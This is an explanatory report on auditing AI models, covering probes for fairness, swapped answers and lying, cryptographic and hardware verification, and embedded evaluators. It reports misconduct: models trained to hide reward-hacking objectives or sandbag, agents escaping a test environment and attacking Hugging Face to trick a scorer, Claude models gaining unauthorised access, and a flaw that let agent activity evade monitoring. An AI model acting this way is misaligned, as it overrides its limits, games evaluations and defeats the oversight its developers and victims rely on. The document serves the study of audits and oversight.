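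The levels of access follow the layers of a neural network. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last produces a score that becomes a decision or a word. At the lowest level, the probe received only the decision or the text. The next level, grey-box access, added the score or, for a language model, a summary of its word probabilities. Higher levels added activations, the numbers produced by the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. No level included the weights or the training data, so the experiments cover only part of the access Casper and colleagues want auditors to have.

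| Task | Models audited | Data available | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Average error |
| Detect that a provider has swapped an answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | AUROC |
| Detect that a language model is lying | 4 open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC |

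A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case yes and no. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

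Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random choices, but the scores are still only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better probe or a different method might do more with the same resources. A poor score therefore does not prove that a task is impossible.

The comparisons are useful because they measure how far more queries can replace access to a model's internals. If a probe with many answers and no access to the internals did as well as one with few answers and full access, a provider that wanted to protect its trade secrets could offer the auditor more queries instead.

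### Measuring a fairness gap

The fairness task used the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = | rate of approval in group A − rate of approval in group B |

Suppose the insurer uses a model to approve or refuse claims, and the model approves 60% of claims from men and 50% of claims from women. The true gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor who submits n typical claims from each group will not measure exactly 10 points, because some samples happen to contain more claims that the model approves. The standard error gives the typical size of this sampling error:

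standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n

With 50 claims per group, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap. Estimates usually fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the auditor could find anything from a 10-point advantage for women to a 30-point advantage for men. With 5,000 claims per group, the standard error is about 1 point, and the auditor would usually find a gap of between 8 and 12 points. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this gap from zero by the usual statistical standard, the auditor would need almost 400 claims per group.

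Seeing inside the model does little to change this. The gap depends on who submits claims and on the model's decisions, which an auditor can already see with black-box access. An auditor with the weights could run as many claims as it liked, but would still need claims like those of real customers.

The experiment supports this reasoning. Goyal and colleagues trained their 1,650 classifiers on artificial data to have gaps of different sizes. The probe then estimated each gap from four to 100 queries, half from each group. Except with the smallest probes, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, or 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A large probe with 100 queries gave quite accurate estimates from the yes-or-no decisions alone.

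These classifiers were tiny, with five input numbers and three hidden layers each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial model. The general result probably will, because it follows from the definition of the gap. It supports O'Neil's view for this kind of audit, though a gap alone doesn't prove discrimination. If the men and women in the example had submitted different kinds of claims, the auditor would need the claims files to find out whether that explained the gap.

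All of this assumes that the provider gives the auditor the same answers it gives everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes how a provider can exploit that assumption to pass a black-box fairness audit.

### Detecting a swapped answer

Goyal and colleagues' second task tested one form of this cheating. An auditor submits a claim that the model would refuse. The provider finds a similar claim that the model would approve and reports the model's response to that one. The auditor has to decide whether the reported response is to the claim it submitted.

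With only the yes-or-no decision, the probes stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries they had learned from, since a "yes" looks the same whichever claim produced it. Averaged over all data amounts and probe sizes, adding the model's score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and preserves details of the claim that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the decision.

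The result depends on how carefully the provider cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes about which the model was roughly as confident as it was about the original. They also tried a less careful method, taking the nearest input with the opposite decision. These nearest inputs lay close to the boundary between yes and no, so their scores were close to zero, and probes with grey-box access, which could see the scores, detected the swaps almost perfectly.

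Black-box auditors may still be able to detect this kind of cheating, despite the score of 0.50. The probe evaluated each response separately. The experiment didn't test whether a human auditor could detect the cheating by submitting several nearly identical claims and looking for inconsistent answers, or by comparing the provider's answers with decisions that real customers had received, much as O'Neil does.

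The experiment may also make internal access look more practical than it is. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on about 1,050 similar classifiers, knowing which responses were genuine, but nobody has a comparable set of labelled copies of Claude. The simulated provider also reported the real activations for the substitute claim, whereas a provider willing to swap answers might falsify the activations too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing a single yes or no, but they say an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

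### Catching a language model in a lie

The third task used the models most similar to those that businesses rent. These were four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Their honest and dishonest replies came from a public collection called Liars' Bench. In the main set, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When asked whether Bishkek was the name of a city, Meta's Llama said it was the capital of Kyrgyzstan if told to be truthful, and a traditional Kyrgyz dish if told to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

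The table gives the average AUROC for the four models with the largest probe. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access mattered most here, and a small amount helped a lot. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The first probe still needed word probabilities, which many APIs do not return. Each hidden layer after the first raised the score by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035.

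A provider might find this encouraging, since it could offer an auditor one layer of activations and keep the rest of the model private, but doing so would still carry some risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's size and other design details from word probabilities alone, and Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

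The benefit of full access also varied by model. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, the text alone gave 0.91 for Google's Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral's model, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. Only for Mistral's model could a large number of transcripts make up for the missing hidden layers. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

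These figures probably understate what an auditor can do with text. The probe received only the word counts of each reply, compressed into 128 numbers, and could not look anything up. In this set, a lie was a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly, so an auditor could have caught the one about Bishkek by checking an atlas. Internal access is more useful for lies that an auditor cannot check, such as a model's false statement about what it knows or intends.

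On those lies the probes did much worse. Goyal and colleagues took the probes trained on the simple statements and tried them, without further training, on three other kinds of lie:

- A user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denies knowing it.
- A user with a harmful purpose asks for the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model gives a different letter from the one it normally chooses.
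- A model describes its own character as the opposite of what it says under neutral conditions.

With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. For the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral's model did no better than guessing. They did slightly better, at about 0.57 and 0.56, when they used word probabilities but no hidden layers. More training data also worsened performance on average for probes that used the hidden layers.

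This is probably because the probes overfitted to one situation. An instruction to deceive may leave its own traces in a model's activations, and a probe can score very well by detecting those traces without learning anything about lying in general. It then fails when a model lies without being told to. An auditor of a commercial model would face this problem because it would not know in advance what kinds of lies to train the probe on.

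Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. One with an AUROC of 0.90 might catch 80% of lies while flagging 16% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 were a lie, then in 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 80 lies and wrongly flag almost 1,600 honest answers, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. The flags could still help an auditor decide which replies to read first, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a provider of selling a dishonest model.

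### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for. Auditors often don't, and Anthropic tested this harder situation in 2025 with an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The objective was a form of reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training instead of doing what the developer wanted. Three of the teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and the training data led to success, while the team limited to the API failed.

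People often cite this first as evidence for white-box access, but the evidence is thin. Only one team worked through the API, on only one model, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky than the other teams. The game also cannot separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because the API team had neither. And the same people could not play again once they knew the answer.

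Anthropic later got around this last problem by having AI agents play. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Many tended to fixate on their early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents needed both the tools for examining activations and those for searching the training data to win.

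The usefulness of the training data supports the case for governing it. A provider with good records could give an auditor something to search, and in this case the search helped reveal a fault in the model's behaviour. There are reasons for caution about the numbers, however. Anthropic developed and tested its agents on the same game, and it notes that they sometimes struggled where a human would not, such as in keeping track of a long investigation.

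### Evidence that black-box tools can do better

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was agreeing with users even when they were wrong. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

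| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many openings for the model's reply, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

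The three best tools were all black-box tools, meaning they used only inputs and outputs. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confession. But they never matched the best black-box tools, and on models with the stronger training they did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

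For one of the hidden behaviours, a black-box tool worked where the others failed. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An agent using ordinary chat rarely noticed, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The agent followed up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

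An auditor with only an API account may still need the provider's help to use these tools, because an ordinary chat service may not let customers write the beginning of the model's reply or submit raw text outside the conversation format. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, which suggests that it partly revealed the training data indirectly. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

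Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often made poor use of their access. When the researchers offered the raw-text tool without a helper model to write the prompts, agents didn't use it at all in two-thirds of their attempts. The output of other tools distracted some agents, which stopped asking the questions that would have worked. A more capable agent, or an experienced human, might get more out of white-box access, so the gap between the tools may partly reflect the user's skill. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that develop gradually during a commercial model's training.

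Black-box audits can fail badly in other settings. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which some models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

Models' written reasoning may be part of the explanation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for medical tasks and had an AI agent look for them. The black-box agent did better on models whose written reasoning relied more openly on the bias, with a correlation of 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. If that holds for commercial models, an auditor who can read a model's reasoning has a considerable advantage over one who sees only the final answer, although people describe both as having black-box access. A provider could then weaken a black-box audit by hiding the reasoning, without changing the model.

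### Choosing access for a particular audit

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. They suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significantly more capable model, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a dramatic advance. Goyal and colleagues would start from the question the auditor has to answer and specify access, data and computing power together.

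The results give some support to this approach. A small update could make the insurer's model less fair to women, and an auditor could measure that with black-box access and a few thousand claims. But the same update could come from a provider that swaps its answers, and black-box probes failed against that. A regulator therefore could not use the size of the update to decide which kind of access to require.

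Such agreements should give as much attention to the amount of data as to the kind of access. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how quickly customers can send requests may prevent evaluators who use the public service from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result. A provider could give every auditor an account but cap it at 100 requests, which would leave them unable to tell a 10-point gap from no gap.

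## Checking a model without seeing it, by private queries and cryptographic proof

An auditor with enough queries can still get a false result if the provider knows which queries are the auditor's. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. The company ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than users did.

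Deeper access would make this harder, but providers have reasons to refuse it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, that design details help competitors, and that training data may contain personal information or expose a company to copyright claims. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their questions private. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, and some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are dangerous in themselves. But a provider can normally read everything sent through its API. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones.

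Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. An AI provider could cheat more easily than a carmaker, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

### Fetching an answer without revealing which one

Private information retrieval is a cryptographic technique for getting one record from a database without revealing which one. The simplest version uses two servers that never communicate, each holding a copy of the database. Suppose the database contains the decisions of the insurer's model, which approved claims 1, 3 and 4 and refused claim 2, and an auditor wants to know the decision on claim 3.

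1. The auditor tosses a coin for each claim to make a random list, which happens to contain claims 1 and 4.
2. It asks the first server whether the number of approvals on that list is odd or even. There are two, so the server returns "even".
3. It adds claim 3 and asks the second server about claims 1, 3 and 4. There are three approvals, so the server returns "odd". (If the coin tosses had already put claim 3 on the list, the auditor would have removed it.)
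4. The two lists differ only in claim 3, so the different replies mean that the model approved it. Matching replies would have meant a refusal.

Each server sees a random list, and every list is equally likely no matter which claim the auditor wants, so no server can identify the claim from its own list. But if the servers compared their lists, they would find the claim immediately.

A provider is one company, so an auditor cannot count on two separate servers, but it can use encryption instead. The provider arranges its model's answers in a table, and the auditor sends an encrypted row of numbers, with a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for every other column. The provider can multiply the table by these numbers without decrypting them, and only the auditor can read the result. The method is secure as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

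### An audit that hides its sample

Goyal and colleagues tried to detect falsified answers after the provider had given them. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot and colleagues instead use private retrieval to make targeted falsification harder. They assume a regulator can compel the provider to take part.

The regulator and the provider first agree on a large set of cases, say 50,000 insurance claims that resemble those of real customers. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short code that commits the provider to its answers, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks 10,000 claims at random and retrieves the answers to them without revealing to the provider which claims it picked.

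The provider could still falsify answers across the whole set. To catch this, the auditor includes some "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because it asked through the public API. If the provider has falsified m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

P = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)<sup>k</sup>

Here q is the chance that the provider cannot tell a canary from any other case.

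Suppose the model's true approval gap between men and women is 10 percentage points and the regulator tolerates 5. In an ordinary audit of 10,000 claims, half from each group, concealing the excess takes at least 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 false answers. For the oblivious audit, Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider can pass with probability 1 − δ if it falsifies this many:

m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n<sub>min</sub>)) × N<sub>min</sub>

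The true gap is d, the tolerance is ε, and n<sub>min</sub> and N<sub>min</sub> are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the full set. The square root is a safety margin, because the provider cannot know which claims the auditor will draw. For a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives about 2,300 false answers, which raises the falsified share from 2.5% to 4.6%. If the provider cannot recognise the canaries, 50 of them would catch the provider about 90% of the time, up from 72%. The formula gives enough false answers to pass, but fewer might also work.

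Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to small classifiers trained on three public datasets, assuming the provider wanted to hide half of each gap between groups. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for a racial gap in predictions of reoffending, and from 20% to 36% for a gender gap in predictions of credit-card default. For a language gap in detecting hate speech, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, partly because the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

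These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. In all seven of the paper's comparisons, the sample was too small for any provider to reach the formula's safety margin, so the figures assume the provider would hide the whole gap instead of half. Most of the improvement in detection comes from that assumption, and the improvement would be smaller against a provider willing to risk failing.

Retrieval takes little computation. Fetching one answer from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, took about a millisecond after setup. An 8-gibibyte table took 3.6 seconds. Most of the provider's work would be running its model on every case, which takes far more computation for a large language model than for a small classifier. Canaries would also be less reliable for a large language model, since even an honest provider's model may word its answer differently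 each time.

Providers might also worry that the auditor could learn more than the answers it retrieves. Godinot and colleagues say it would not, but private information retrieval, as usually defined, guarantees only the auditor's privacy. A provider with trade secrets would want separate proof that the particular scheme protects the rest of its table.

### Proving that a particular model gave an answer

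A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a barman checking a driver's licence. He sees the customer's name and address, although he only needs to know that the customer is old enough to drink. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the customer is old enough without revealing anything else on the licence.

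For an AI model, the provider would publish a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then send a proof with each answer, showing that those weights produced the answer from the given input. The provider would gain much less from recognising an auditor, because an answer from a different model would fail the check. But customers would need proofs for the same commitment, or the provider could serve them a different model. The provider would also still see the test questions, as Bucknall and colleagues note about existing proposals for zero-knowledge audits.

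The main obstacle is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds for both, but its proof covers just the values along a path through the network, so it is a less thorough check than a proof of the whole calculation. The provider also has to disclose the few weights on that path, because the proof includes them.

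*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which lets many computers share the work. It reports proof sizes for layers up to 768 numbers wide. Even the small OPEN-1B has layers 2,048 wide, and commercial models are much larger.

### Trusting a chip instead

Attestation is much faster because it relies on secure hardware instead of a mathematical proof of every calculation. The hardware provides an enclave, a sealed-off environment with encrypted memory. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash, or identifying code, of its software. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expected.

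In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to link an audit to the model that customers later use. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the result, with hashes of the model and the test. Customers then send their questions to another enclave, which loads a model only if it matches the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. Abraham and Bucknall found no such link at any of the nine providers they scored.

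The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. An ordinary graphics chip running the uncompressed model produced 202. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam from 58.9% to 51.4%, so audit results for the compressed copy would not describe a full-size model served to customers.

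Newer Nvidia graphics chips support enclaves directly. Nvidia puts the extra computation at less than 5%, a figure cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

Users of an enclave still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the cloud company would have to collude to break the guarantees. However, a leaked key or a software flaw could also break them, and Schnabl and colleagues list several attacks that researchers have found. Repeating an audit on different makers' chips would let each party choose which result to believe. But it would also put copies of the secrets in more places, and one faulty chip could leak them.

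### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

In a mutually private evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model and the provider never sees the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the trial.

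On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first evaluations with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an independent research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The evaluation ran in an enclave on Google's cloud. Both sides checked the signed hash of the enclave's software, then uploaded their encrypted model, questions and code. The enclave ran the code only after both had approved it. Whoever launches such an enclave can switch it off but gets no other special power.

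Each side's code may contain trade secrets, but code that the other side cannot read might copy that side's data and send it out. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave restricts those parts to an approved list of functions that cannot send anything out.

Google did not fully meet this condition in the pilot. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code could not be inspected or restricted to the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing to some extent. The pilot is good evidence that such an evaluation is practical, but Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, do not report how Gemini scored. The model ran on a single graphics chip, while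 the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether a test is any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators. They also quote Anthropic on an early audit by the evaluator now called METR. After reading the final report, the company realised it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the method. In a double-blind test, the evaluator gains independence but loses some of that help.

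| Tool | What it can establish | Whom or what one must still trust | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | The cryptography and the proof software | Minutes for one run of a 7-billion-weight model |
| Attestation | This software and model ran on a genuine chip | The chip maker, and the cloud company not to collude with it | Under 5% extra computation on recent chips, by Nvidia's figures |
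| Mutually private evaluation | The model took the test without either side seeing the other's secrets | The same companies, plus any code that nobody inspected | Little extra computation, but much legal work and code review |

Ansari rates how close such tools are to general use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. Ansari estimates that attested answers are two to three years away, more because of the vendors' product decisions than because of missing technology. Google and Amazon, for example, both sold enclaves but did not use them to attest the answers of their API models. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware-backed certificates for each answer need roughly five to ten years of research. None of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The highest levels of audit assurance that Brundage and colleagues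 propose may need tools of this kind.

### Why a valid proof does not make a model safe

If a provider committed to weights that contain a backdoor, every zero-knowledge proof would still pass, because those weights did produce the answers. Similarly, an enclave running Grok in July 2025 would have issued a valid attestation while the system was praising Hitler. If the hash had covered the system prompt, outsiders could have seen that the prompt had changed, but they would have had to read it or test the bot to learn that the change was harmful.

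A test result attached to the proof is only as useful as the test. The clinic could receive a valid attestation that its assistant is the model that passed a safety exam, and the assistant could still book a Thursday appointment for a patient with chest pain because the exam didn't cover that symptom. The attestation would usefully rule out a swapped model, but the clinic would still have to do the same testing.

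### What it takes to verify the training data

All of these tools start from a finished model. To check how a model was made, auditors need details of its training, which the fully open OPEN-1B provides. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages, in 80,957 steps, and published a hash for each step. If a step had used an undisclosed document, an auditor who replayed that step would get a different hash.

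Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B on 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 29.5 days. Fixing the order of calculations made training about five times slower than with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, they used a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scored lower on average on a set of standard tests (25.4 against 31.9). Replaying the whole run on one H100 at the same speed would take more than three and a half years. They describe the library that makes the arithmetic repeatable as proprietary, so the volunteers who are to share the replaying depend on software from the company they are checking.

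A provider of a closed model could not accept these terms, because auditors need the training data to replay a step. A zero-knowledge proof of training might allow a similar check without disclosing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights, but it does so by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results, which is far from proving a commercial training run.

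Verified data governance would therefore require either full disclosure or proofs that nobody has yet produced at that scale. Even after confirming every document in OPEN-1B's training data, an auditor would still have to query the model to find out what it had learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that a replay does not remove a model's biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present.

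## METR's work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Cryptography and secure chips let evaluators check a model without seeing the provider's secrets. In an embedded assessment, the provider instead brings independent evaluators into its offices, gives them much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, and relies on contracts and supervision to protect its secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those inspectors have a legal right to enter, but an AI company that volunteers for an embedded assessment decides whom to admit, for how long and on what terms.

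METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of this work so far, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR to look into the agents' behaviour, and on 26 August the investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

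OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days to clear these up. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

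OpenAI set the period the three investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they had seven agreed questions to answer. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read all of this in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not query the main model involved, an internal prototype. They could read what it had written but couldn't test whether it would behave the same way in a similar situation.

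The visit still revealed facts that OpenAI had not published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the investigators' 91 pages with a 37-page report that OpenAI released the same day. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The usual account was that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce those. A company that believed the usual account might guard the answers and neglect the scorer.

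The investigators' terms excluded some of the most important questions. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and Forlini concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate. But the investigators' period ended on 13 July, and their terms excluded OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of why it took a week to notice.

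### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. According to the report's opening statement, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

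In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this influenced some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Even if every fact in the report is right, readers cannot treat its tone as independent of OpenAI's goodwill.

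Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation, the only external inquiry into the attack, as evidence that outside auditors still have too little authority. They object to its size, its fixed questions, the lack of access to the main model and OpenAI's power to redact. Wijk and colleagues call it an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for sharing raw evidence with outsiders during a company's own inquiry, but a poor one for letting the company under investigation choose the dates.

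### What evaluators can find from inside

METR had already worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The staff member found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor with an API account could not have found it by sending Claude questions, because customers' requests do not go through the monitoring system.

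Preparing records for an outside evaluator can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it had not had to assemble complete records for METR.

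These findings concern how companies use their models internally. They matter to the public because a provider's own agents can cause harm before any customer uses them, as happened to Hugging Face. They are less useful to the insurer, which wants to know whether the Claude model it rents will misread an exclusion clause.

### The standing arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators under a voluntary agreement with the White House.

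Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Anthropic says it cannot publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious users or competitors, but evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions. The company compares them to resident bank examiners. Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own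 independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four assessors, each with a separate scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail.

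| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Its risk assessments, subject to narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, probably, monitoring | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
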